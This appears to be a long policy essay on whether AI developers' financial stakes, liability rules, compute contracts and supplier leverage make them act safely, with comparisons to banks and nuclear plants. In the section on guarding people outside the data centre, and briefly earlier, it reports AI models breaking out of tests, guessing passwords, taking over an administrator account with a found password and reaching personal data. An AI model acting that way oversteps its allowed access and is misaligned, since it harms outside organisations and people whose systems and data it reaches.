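A company that cannot pay the full damages it might owe is judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 treats a possible bill of $100,000 exactly like a bill of $30,000. An electricity company with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and may then spend too little on making it safe.

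In Shavell's model, people choose how much care to take, and more care makes an accident less likely. Under strict liability, where they must pay for any harm they cause, people with very few assets take no care, and above that level care increases with wealth. By the same logic, the owners of an AI start-up worth $20 billion would expect to lose at most $200 million from the 1 per cent risk in the invented case, so they have much less reason to be careful than the owners of a giant company with an identical AI model.

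The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where only the careless pay. Suppose that $10 billion of testing would cut the added risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, saving the public $50 billion in expected harm. Under strict liability the owners would save only $7.5 billion, so they would skip the tests. Under a negligence rule, if the tests cleared the company of negligence, they would save the owners the whole $15 billion, so the owners would pay for them. But the owners would then release the model, even though the remaining expected harm of $50 billion would exceed their net gain of $20 billion. Shavell likewise notes that people who escape liability by taking care may still engage in a dangerous activity too often.

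Insurance could in principle cover the gap between a company's value and the harm. But in Shavell's first example, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that the buyer would not have to bear if uninsured, so a buyer with few assets may sensibly go without. AI developers may be unable to buy full cover even if they want it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, quoted in IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*, that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophe. In 2025 OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

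*Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, distinguishes a company that cannot pay for a harm from one that escapes blame for it, though writers often treat the two as the same problem. The invented case shows why an official should distinguish them too. If the harm is $10,000 billion, the owners lose everything once they have to pay for 15 per cent of it, so making them liable for the other 85 per cent would not change their decision.

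Amodei has also rejected the idea that liability alone can ensure safety, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's post on the thezvi blog, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but cannot ensure safety alone, because "the incentives do not line up."

### A catastrophe that would kill the owners too

Limited liability protects an owner's house and savings, but not the owner's life in a catastrophe that kills everyone. If the 1 per cent risk in the invented case were a risk of human extinction, a founder with 2 per cent of the company would expect to make a net $300 million from the release but would also face a 1 per cent chance of dying. Most people who already had billions would presumably refuse. The founder cannot insure against this danger or sell it to someone else, so it meets two of the conditions for an owner to take care, and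 meets them better than any shareholding does.

Some insiders think the danger is real. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, but stressed that the risk from current models is low.

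Share prices are unlikely to reflect the risk of extinction. An investor who expects a rival to win will sell, but one who fears extinction gains nothing by switching companies, because every investment would be worthless. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* made fun of this difficulty by drafting a risk factor that warned investors about the collapse of civilisation. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that Anthropic's actual prospectus similarly warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

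The founders' fear for their own lives may still not protect everyone else. They act on their own estimate of the risk, and a founder who puts it at 0.01 per cent will accept what someone else would call reckless. Researchers who consider the risk intolerable may also leave, as Coxon did, so the people still in charge are likely to be more optimistic than those who left. A founder's willingness to share the danger suggests that the founder thinks it is small, but is only weak evidence that the founder is right.

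The founders may also gain more than other people from taking the risk, in health as well as money and fame. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he feels the urgency personally. A sixty-year-old might have a 10 per cent chance of dying from disease in the next decade, which a powerful AI would halve. Accepting a 1 per cent risk of extinction to get that AI would improve the sixty-year-old's chance of survival by 4 percentage points. A twenty-year-old with a 1 per cent chance of dying from disease would gain only half a point from the AI and bear the same extinction risk, and so would be worse off overall. The bargain is also bad for anyone who wants humanity to outlive them.

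A founder may also believe that a rival will build the dangerous system anyway. If the rival's release alone would create a 0.9 per cent risk and a second release would raise the total to 1 per cent, the founder's release adds only 0.1 percentage points. By holding back, the founder would give up the whole profit to remove a tenth of the risk.

### Two developers and one disaster

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, are each worth $1,500 billion and each have a new model ready to release. Each release adds a 2 per cent chance of a disaster that would destroy the value of both companies, so each release costs each company $30 billion on average. Anthropic's prospectus describes a milder version of this danger, in which a serious incident at any frontier developer could provoke a backlash against the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors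 include blowback from runaway AI*.

If one company releases its model and the other waits, the first takes $40 billion of business from the second. If both release, neither gains business from the other. The table shows the average result for each, in billions of dollars.

| | Birch waits | Birch releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder waits** | Alder 0, Birch 0 | Alder −70, Birch +10 |
| **Alder releases** | Alder +10, Birch −70 | Alder −60, Birch −60 |

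Alder does better by releasing, whatever Birch does. If Birch waits, Alder gains $10 billion instead of nothing, and if Birch releases, Alder loses $60 billion instead of $70 billion. Birch faces the same choice, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Both release, and each ends up $60 billion worse off than if both had waited. The owners know they have a great deal to lose, yet their stakes push them towards the disaster. Someone who owned half of each company would want both to wait.

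The result depends on how much business a company loses by waiting. If each company lost $25 billion instead of $40 billion, the loss would be less than the $30 billion that a release costs in added risk, and each would wait even if the other did not. An official who hears that a developer cannot afford to slow down alone should therefore ask how much money the developer would lose by waiting.

### The 2026 calls for shared limits

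Leaders of the top AI developers have described their position in much the same way. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that employees of AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government in July 2026 to help build the means to slow AI development. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) described a growing consensus that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could risk slowing down alone. Also in July, Altman proposed an international body that could guard against "commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

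Amodei's essay followed on 12 September, after hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He sorted his proposals by who would have to cooperate. Anthropic would immediately give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress would need the cooperation of other companies in democratic countries, and a third step would also need that of authoritarian governments. Anthropic took a similar line with investors in its prospectus where, according to thezvi, it treats pacing as a matter for the whole industry and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to help build the next AI.

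In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to cross certain limits until they can monitor their models better. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that shared standards are essential for progress to continue without putting more cautious developers "at a competitive disadvantage". They wrote that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

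In the example, Alder and Birch could escape their dilemma by signing a contract to wait, but real developers might break the law by doing so. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that US courts may treat an agreement between competitors to slow down as a restriction of output. If a court decides that the agreement has no other purpose, it is illegal however good the safety reasons. Amodei's essay therefore mentions government mediation or waivers of antitrust rules. He prefers regulation because it would also bind companies unwilling to cooperate, according to a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*.

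These statements are useful evidence because the people making them know the business, and Amodei owns nearly $20 billion of his company's shares. If such a stake were enough to make a developer go at the right speed, Amodei would not need a law to slow down his rivals. But the statements are also convenient for the companies, since blaming competitors excuses a company from stopping and shared limits might protect the leaders. The American Conservative argues that the rules would strangle new companies that cannot afford to comply. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts Amodei's account of commercial incentives but doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down.

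Both companies have also done some of what they say is too costly to do alone. Besides OpenAI's pause, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. *Same Song, New Ticker*, in the newsletter Tech Trenches, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise does not prove that investors welcomed the delay, but it does not suggest that they saw six weeks as a heavy loss either. Companies may still be unable to afford a longer pause.

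### When competition rewards safety

Competition can also favour careful developers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a race to the top, though he admits it works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that rivals who follow Anthropic copy its pace as well as its precautions.

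*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the commercial side of this mathematically. A single provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the harm as a fine or a damaged reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training. The provider first chooses how much to do, then bargains with the agencies over its fee, and then each agency decides whether to add more.

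The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. When an agency decides what to spend, it considers how a safer chatbot would lower its costs and win it business from other agencies, but ignores their losses. In the example of Alder and Birch, the same desire to take a rival's business made both companies less safe. The results differ because an unsafe chatbot costs the agency that uses it, while half the owners' losses from each developer's release fall on its rival.

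Even in Tsoy's model, competition does not always increase safety, because it also cuts the profits that fund safety work. The provider, a company like Anthropic or OpenAI, may also spend too little on safety, because its work benefits every agency but the fees it negotiates give it only part of what that work is worth. The agencies might all be better off if they paid for more safety work, but they don't because each negotiates separately.

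Tsoy's model covers everyday errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophic harm. It also assumes that the agencies lose something when accidents happen. A travel agency hears about bad advice from the customer who received it. But if a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital may have no contract with the developer, and so no business to take elsewhere.

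## Judging a stake in computing power

Unlike that hospital, the companies that supply an AI developer's machines have very large contracts with the developer. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) added up the signed contracts for AI computing power and found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the buyers for nearly all of the total value. This money looks like the sort of stake Ireton trusted, since a data centre can't quickly be moved abroad, but how careful it makes its holder depends on the holder's position.

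| Holder | Loss from a harmful release | Loss from a 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that owns its machines (Google, Meta, SpaceX) | Damages and lost customers, with the machines there for creditors to seize | Sales of the new model, less what the machines earn on other work |
| Cloud company that rents machines to a developer (Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle) | Rent and the value of any shares, if the developer fails | Little, if the developer owes a minimum payment |
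| Chip maker that invests in its customers (Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom) | The value of its shares and guarantees, and future orders if governments restrict AI | Little on chips already sold, though later orders may slip |
| Developer bound by compute commitments (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Damages and lost customers, while the rent continues | Sales of the new model, while the rent continues |

### Owners, landlords and chip makers

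A developer that owns its machines can usually withstand a delay best, because it has other uses for them. Google can run its search engine on chips that a new model does not yet need, or rent them out. SpaceX told investors, in a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes, that it could use its machines to train its own Grok models and also rent some of that capacity to customers such as Anthropic. But even developers that own machines lease some of their data centres. Meta has disclosed more than $800 billion of future spending commitments, and Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that a little under half of that is for data-centre leases that have not started.

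A cloud company has less reason to care whether an AI developer renting its computers releases a model this month or next. Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion and Amazon $110 billion over several years, and owes the money even if it leaves the machines idle, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic wrote in a draft prospectus quoted in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Google and Amazon would lose some sales commission during a delay. They kept roughly 16 cents of each dollar of Claude sales through their platforms in 2025, according to a Reuters estimate in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). But both also sell their own AI models and might gain customers while Anthropic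 waited.

Companies that rent computing power to AI developers fear that their customers will be unable to pay. On 4 December 2026 investors learned that OpenAI's revenue had levelled off at about $50 billion a year. Oracle's shares fell 9.4 per cent that day, and those of CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, fell 12.2 per cent. OpenAI may account for as much as 45 per cent of Oracle's order book, according to a German analysis, *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026). Shares in Meta, which does not supply OpenAI, hardly moved, according to *Hyperscaler-Aktien nach dem OpenAI-Schock*. Oracle's shareholders were reacting to OpenAI's weak sales, and most would presumably have welcomed a release that improved them.

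A chip maker's investment can be misleading because the money may come back as orders. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft and to use Nvidia's systems, according to tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which then buys $30 billion of chips that cost $12 billion to make. The chip maker earns $18 billion on the chips, so it is still $8 billion ahead if its shares in the developer become worthless. Weiss argues more generally in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that investors in AI companies can profit through side deals, and that large technology companies often invest for strategic reasons.

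Broadcom has more to lose. In October 2026 four financial firms agreed to fund a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must cover any gap between 72.5 per cent of the outstanding debt and the equipment's sale price, as UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* explains. If $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. The guarantee could cost Broadcom up to about $43 billion, and few customers other than Anthropic can use these chips. Broadcom therefore has a strong interest in Anthropic's survival, which gives it reason to oppose both a release that could ruin Anthropic and a delay that could leave Anthropic short of cash.

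### Guarding the chips and the weights

The old argument that owners protect what they own works well for theft and damage. A burnt data centre earns nothing, and a thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of the training without paying for it. The developer loses in both cases and can take steps to prevent both.

Anthropic has spent heavily on security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It also delayed training its next model by six weeks, partly to make the weights harder to steal. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one, but accepts that the schedule probably did change, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.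 A company has an obvious motive to protect its main asset, whether or not anyone checks.

The developer's motive to protect its model may still be too weak if the thief is a hostile state. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $50 billion in lost business, but cost everyone, including the developer, a total of $500 billion because a foreign army or intelligence service would also have the model. Suppose also that spending $5 billion on extra security would cut the chance of theft by 2 percentage points. This would reduce the developer's expected loss by only $1 billion, so it wouldn't buy the security, even though the total expected loss would fall by $10 billion.

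States are also the hardest attackers to stop from stealing model weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the RAND researcher Sella Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways of attacking a developer to get its weights and described five levels of security. They thought the highest level, meant to withstand the best-equipped states, was not yet achievable and would require government help. A successful theft could immediately close a foreign rival's gap with a particular model. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese laboratories could not learn from American work.

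Renting further weakens the incentive to protect model weights. If a thief copies a developer's weights from a rented data centre, the cloud provider still has its chips and still collects the rent. It would lose the trust of its other customers, which is a serious loss for a cloud company, but Google and Amazon are guarding a competitor's property.

### Guarding people outside the data centre

In 2026, models from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' computers during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google's model entered the systems of three companies, in one case by guessing passwords. While working on a task that had no solution, an early Anthropic model found a stored password, took over an administrator's account on a stranger's system, changed settings and reached someone's personal data,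 according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). The intrusions caused problems for outsiders, but the developers kept their chips and weights.

Some precautions protect both the developer and the public. A testing partner had mistakenly left Anthropic's models connected to the internet. A cluster with no outside connection would have prevented this and also kept thieves out. An official can therefore give a developer some credit for such a cluster, even if the developer built it to protect trade secrets. That credit ends when the model is released, because a criminal can then use it through a paid account to harm people without access to the weights, however secure the data centre is.

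### What a delay costs when the rent is fixed

A developer that rents computing capacity for $100 billion a year pays about $274 million a day, or $24.7 billion over 90 days. That annual cost is realistic, since Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's five largest deals will average $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. A 90-day delay is also realistic, since Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build a stronger one.

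Such a delay costs the company the income it gives up, which depends on how the company uses the machines in the meantime. In this example, they would earn $400 million a day with the new model. The $24.7 billion in rent is not a cost of the delay, because the company owes it whether it releases the model or waits.

| Use of the machines during the delay | Income per day | Cost of a 90-day delay |
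|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $36.0bn |
| Serving older models, with some customers lost to rivals | $340m | $5.4bn |
| Serving older models to customers who were waiting for capacity | $400m | Nothing |

The last row is plausible. Anthropic told investors that customers want more computing than it can supply, and that it runs its machines as one pool for training, research and customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least two-thirds of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. When Anthropic postpones a training run, it can give the machines to paying customers or to safety work. Smaller research projects continued while it delayed its next model, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, although the company also held back the general release of some advanced models.

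These figures leave out the loss of a technical lead, which may last longer than 90 days. Amodei says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Tech Trenches reports that he wrote in October that holding back the Mythos model from February to June probably gave up a good part of a lead of several months. The leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so even six weeks matters among them. The loss to Chinese rivals may be smaller because, as ChinaTalk points out, they learn from American models after release. If American companies held every model for an extra six months, the Chinese would also have to wait about six months for something to copy.

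### How much Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Anthropic's commitments of $895.4 billion include data-centre leases and had risen to about $900.9 billion by 10 November. OpenAI does not publish such a total. AIStockWire's count allows a fairer comparison because it excludes data-centre leases for both companies. The revenue figures below are Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four and OpenAI's reported annual rate at the end of November.

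| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Signed computing contracts | $671.5bn | $730.4bn |
| Revenue at a yearly rate | $68bn | About $50bn |
| Contracts as a multiple of revenue | 10 | 15 |
| Contracts that the buyer cannot cancel | $441.7bn | None disclosed |
| Contracts that the buyer can partly cancel | $218bn | $42.4bn |
| Other or undisclosed terms | $11.8bn | $688bn |

OpenAI's column has a blank because there is no public filing, and its contracts may be just as strict. Many of the sums are upper limits. "Cannot cancel" has exceptions, since Anthropic may leave its Google, Amazon and Microsoft deals if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it.

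Anthropic has more freedom in later years than it does now. Of its $895.4 billion in commitments, $213.8 billion still depends on suppliers meeting conditions or is open to withdrawal by one side, according to Radar Digital. Only $4.3 billion of that falls within the $69.8 billion due in the year to September 2027. But Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit at the end of September 2026, enough to cover those payments twice. It could pay for a 90-day delay, and it did postpone a training run with all these commitments in place.

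If a slowdown lasting years held Anthropic's revenue at $68 billion a year, the company could not pay the $103 billion a year for its five largest deals. It signed them expecting better models to bring in much more money, so it has a financial reason to resist any law that would hold back its growth for long. Amodei is asking for limits on the pace of development anyway, which counts in his favour, though the waits he has proposed are short. OpenAI may feel the pressure sooner. Its $300 billion contract with Oracle starts in 2027, and if its revenue is still flat by then, older models may not attract enough customers to use the added computing power.

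Suppliers can also build this pressure into their financing terms. Anthropic may pay some of its Broadcom rent with up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. The notes carry 9 per cent interest, or 13 per cent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. If a delay caused it to miss them, it would owe about $1.7 billion more in interest a year on the full amount. Officials reviewing a developer's contracts should look for such clauses, because the headline total does not show how much they could make caution cost.

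Large commitments also leave less for victims if a developer fails. In a US bankruptcy, unsecured suppliers and people the company has injured generally share whatever is left. If a hospital goes bankrupt, for example, its landlord's claim for unpaid rent can reduce the compensation for patients it injured.

### What the FTC found in 2025, and what has changed

In January 2025 staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The FTC had ordered the companies to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained shares in the developers and certain rights to part of their revenue, along with some rights to be consulted, to control particular decisions and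 to be the exclusive supplier. The developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services.

The partners shared technical and financial information that other companies could not get. The staff worried that developers would find it expensive to switch suppliers and that rivals might struggle to get chips and engineers. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

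Exclusivity has weakened since then. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing in October 2025, in the restructuring that brought Microsoft a $250 billion commitment. OpenAI now also has $138 billion in contracts with Amazon. Like Anthropic, it can bargain with several suppliers, although Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon still account for more than half of the $1.57 trillion in AIStockWire's count.

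The link between investment and spending has grown stronger. According to the investment firm InterCapital, Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, with $20 billion of it dependent on milestones, and Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Google and AMD likewise tie part of their funding to leases or to the installation of their equipment. The FTC staff's concern about information still applies, since Anthropic's cloud partners can see its prices and commercial terms, and Business Standard reports that this could influence how they allocate computing power.

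### The power to cut off a developer

A cloud company can physically stop a dangerous model by turning off the machines it runs on, a power that no trustee or small shareholder has. Cloud companies have used this power against other customers. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, because of violent posts. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. In both cases the company acted after the customer's conduct had become a public scandal. Parler was online again with another host about five weeks later.

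An AI developer would be a much more expensive customer to lose. Hindustan Times reported from the prospectus that Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready, so SpaceX would give up about $37 billion a year by ending the deal. A supplier also might not be the more cautious partner. In 2022, Microsoft tested an OpenAI model in India before the companies' joint safety board had approved it.

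Contracts further limit a supplier's power to withdraw computing capacity. Neither side can cancel Anthropic's Broadcom leases unless the other defaults, and a harmful release counts as a default only if the lease defines it as one. Either side can end the SpaceX agreements, but only with 90 days' notice. That is far too long to wait when a model is already causing harm, and it gives the two sides plenty of time to negotiate.

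The power works much better as leverage. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, and Anthropic has since agreed to rent more than twice as much. SpaceX competes with Anthropic and could threaten to give notice in order to get a higher price, or a say in what Anthropic releases and when. Suppliers can also exert pressure without making threats. Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor and have not been willing to provide all the capacity it needs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. Weiss warns that even trustees who want only what is best for society may give in to such pressure if the company would otherwise fail.

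A supplier's power to cut off a developer's computing would be a better safeguard if the supplier had to use it when a regulator or court ordered, and could not use it at short notice for commercial reasons. An official could ask for both terms in the contract. The regulator or court, which has no rental income to lose and no rival model to sell, would then decide when to cut off the developer. A government with its own chips, as public compute schemes propose, could cut off only the models running on them.

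### Networks that give votes for stakes

Some computer networks apply the old argument automatically by giving more say to whoever has put in more money or machinery. In the 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin, the pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto described its system as "essentially one-CPU-one-vote". Computers compete to add the next batch of transactions to a shared record, and those with more processing power win more often. If a computer includes a false transaction, the others ignore its batch, and its owner has wasted the electricity used to produce it.

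Ethereum, another such network, has used deposits instead since 2022. Each participant locks up at least 32 units of its currency and has votes in proportion to the deposit. The software deducts small sums from participants who go offline and larger ones from those who sign two contradictory versions of the record. If many participants sign contradictory versions at about the same time, each can lose the whole deposit. The deposit is a better guarantee than a listed share because withdrawal takes time, so someone who cheats cannot easily sell before being penalized.

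A few networks extend this to AI. In Gensyn's 2022 design, people who rent out their machines for training leave a deposit, others repeat parts of the calculation, and whoever did the work wrongly loses their deposit. In Bittensor, participants score the output of AI suppliers, and the network weights their scores by the tokens they have staked. Those whose scores stray from the weighted majority earn less, so someone who spots a danger that the large holders have missed may lose income by reporting it.

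All these penalties depend on faults that other computers can detect, such as a contradictory signature, a missing machine or an incorrect result. They don't cover harm to third parties, so a participant whose machine correctly trains a model to write ransomware still gets the deposit back and collects the fee.

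## Comparing with banks, nuclear plants, polluters and nursing homes

Bank failures, reactor shutdowns and pollution from chemical plants are common enough for researchers to check whether owners with more to lose caused less harm. The most convincing studies compare how firms changed after a new law, court ruling or sale with how unaffected firms changed over the same period. There are too few AI developers for that kind of comparison, so other industries offer the closest thing to a test of the old argument that owners with more at stake cause less harm.

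### Bank chiefs with fortunes in their own banks

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) examined 95 US banks to see whether those whose chief executives had the most at stake came through the 2008 crisis best, as they should have if large shareholdings made their owners prudent. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options worth $35.6 million, and the median holding was about eight times the chief executive's pay for the year. James Cayne's stake in Bear Stearns was worth more than $1 billion, and Richard Fuld's stake in Lehman Brothers was worth $911.5 million.

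Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured each chief executive's stake by the dollars the chief would gain if the bank's shares rose by 1 per cent. They then tracked shareholder returns from July 2007 to the end of 2008, allowing for each bank's size, valuation and earlier returns. A stake one standard deviation larger, which meant nearly five times as large, went with a shareholder return 9.6 percentage points lower and a 2008 return on equity 10.5 points lower. The percentage of the bank that the chief owned made no reliable difference.

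Fahlenbrach and Stulz looked at the bank chiefs' trades in 2007 and 2008 and found no sign that the chiefs had cut their holdings, so the chiefs took enormous losses along with everyone else. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the chiefs most likely took risks they believed were good for shareholders and did not see the crisis coming.

Other researchers think the chief executives had less to lose than their shareholdings suggest. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated that the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman took out about $1.4 billion and $1 billion respectively in cash bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008. Executives who have already taken out that much have less reason to avoid risking the rest. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) call this the managerial incentives hypothesis, which holds that pay schemes led executives to take excessive risks that benefited them at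 the expense of long-term shareholders.

Neither account supports treating a founder's shareholding as proof of prudence. Either a billion-dollar stake did not help its holder see the danger, as Fahlenbrach and Stulz's account implies, or the holder had already moved much of the money out of danger, as their critics argue. The study covers only one crisis. It also measures losses to shareholders instead of harm to outsiders, but this makes the result more striking, because a chief executive's stake should work best at protecting shareholders' money.

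### Banks where shareholders have more power

A bank's shareholders may also want more risk than its managers do. On average, the banks in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample had about $6.70 of shareholders' money, strictly defined, for every $100 of assets. Most of the rest came from depositors and other lenders. If the assets lose $20 in value, the shareholders lose their $6.70 and others bear the remaining $13.30. A manager with a career and salary to protect may be more cautious than an investor who owns shares in thirty other companies.

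*Bank Governance, Regulation, and Risk Taking* (Laeven and Levine, 2009) compared banks in dozens of countries and found that those whose shareholders had more power took more risk. It also found that the effect of a regulation depends on who owns the bank. The same rule can lower risk at a bank with many small shareholders and raise it at a bank with one dominant owner, or the reverse. The comparison cannot prove that shareholder power caused the extra risk, since investors who like risk may seek out banks they can control. But it fits Jensen and Meckling's theory of indebted companies, and it gives officials no reason to expect that giving shareholders more votes would make a company safer for anyone else.

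### Bankers who could lose more than their shares

From the 1860s until the 1930s, the owner of a $100 share in a failed American national bank could lose the share and also have to pay the bank's creditors up to another $100. Many states applied this double liability to the banks they chartered, while others limited shareholders' losses to what they had invested, so economists have been able to compare the two rules.

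Richard Grossman found in 2001 that banks under double liability generally took less risk, except in periods of widespread financial distress. Benjamin Esty reported in 1998 that banks under stricter liability held fewer risky assets and were less inclined to add more as their net worth fell, when limited liability makes gambling most tempting. Unlike Grossman, Felipe Aldunate and colleagues found a benefit in a crisis. They compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks in neighbouring states during the Great Depression, and found in 2019 that extra liability reduced the chance of failure by about 30 per cent.

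These studies compare states, which may differ in other ways. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compares individual bankers. For most of the nineteenth century, a wife's money became her husband's when they married, and his creditors could take it. New England's states then passed laws that protected her property. A banker who married before his state passed its law could lose the couple's whole fortune, while one who married afterwards could lose only his own part.

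Between 1867 and 1880, banks run by men who had married under the new laws borrowed more, were slower to admit losses and made more risky and fraudulent loans than banks run by men who had married earlier. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. In a 2018 draft of the paper, Koudijs and colleagues reported that the effect was greatest for bankers with relatively wealthy wives. Those men had gained the most protection, so this is what one would expect if the money at risk was the cause.

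Bankers with more to lose might have refused to fund anything new, which would also have been bad for the public. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, the same three economists tested this using data on about 1,000 manufacturing firms from the 1870 census. Firms in counties with more banking capital were more likely to have installed steam engines, then an expensive new technology. It made no difference whether the bankers in charge had married before or after the law changed. The extra liability seems to have discouraged bad loans without discouraging this kind of investment.

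The New England bankers and the bank chiefs of 2006 both had a great deal of their own money at stake. But the New England bankers could lose more than they had invested in the bank, so they still had something to lose after its shares became worthless. They also ran much smaller and simpler banks, where they could judge borrowers themselves.

### Nuclear plants that lose money when they stop

The best evidence for the old argument comes from the US nuclear industry, where many people expected the opposite. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power producers. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs plus a profit. The new owners sold electricity at the market price and kept any revenue above their costs, so critics feared that they would cut corners.

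*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared reactors that utilities sold with reactors that were not sold, before and after the sales, and found that safety improved at the sold ones. According to Hausman's summary for the London School of Economics, the sold reactors had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer unplanned power changes, which indicate that something has malfunctioned. Their workers also received less radiation. Safety improved even though the reactors were running more of the time, which gave them more opportunity to go wrong. The estimates are imprecise because unsafe events are rare.

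Hausman's explanation is that an unsafe plant gets shut down and stops earning. Most of a reactor's costs are the same whether it runs or not, so an owner who sells at the market price loses a lot of profit on every idle day. A reactor of 1,000 megawatts produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day. If each sells for $40 and costs $10 in fuel and other running costs, a shutdown costs the owner $720,000 a day, or $21.6 million over 30 days. Maintenance that costs $1 million and makes a 30-day shutdown 10 percentage points less likely saves $2.16 million on average, so the owner pays for it. A utility whose regulator lets it recover its costs from customers gains less from such maintenance.

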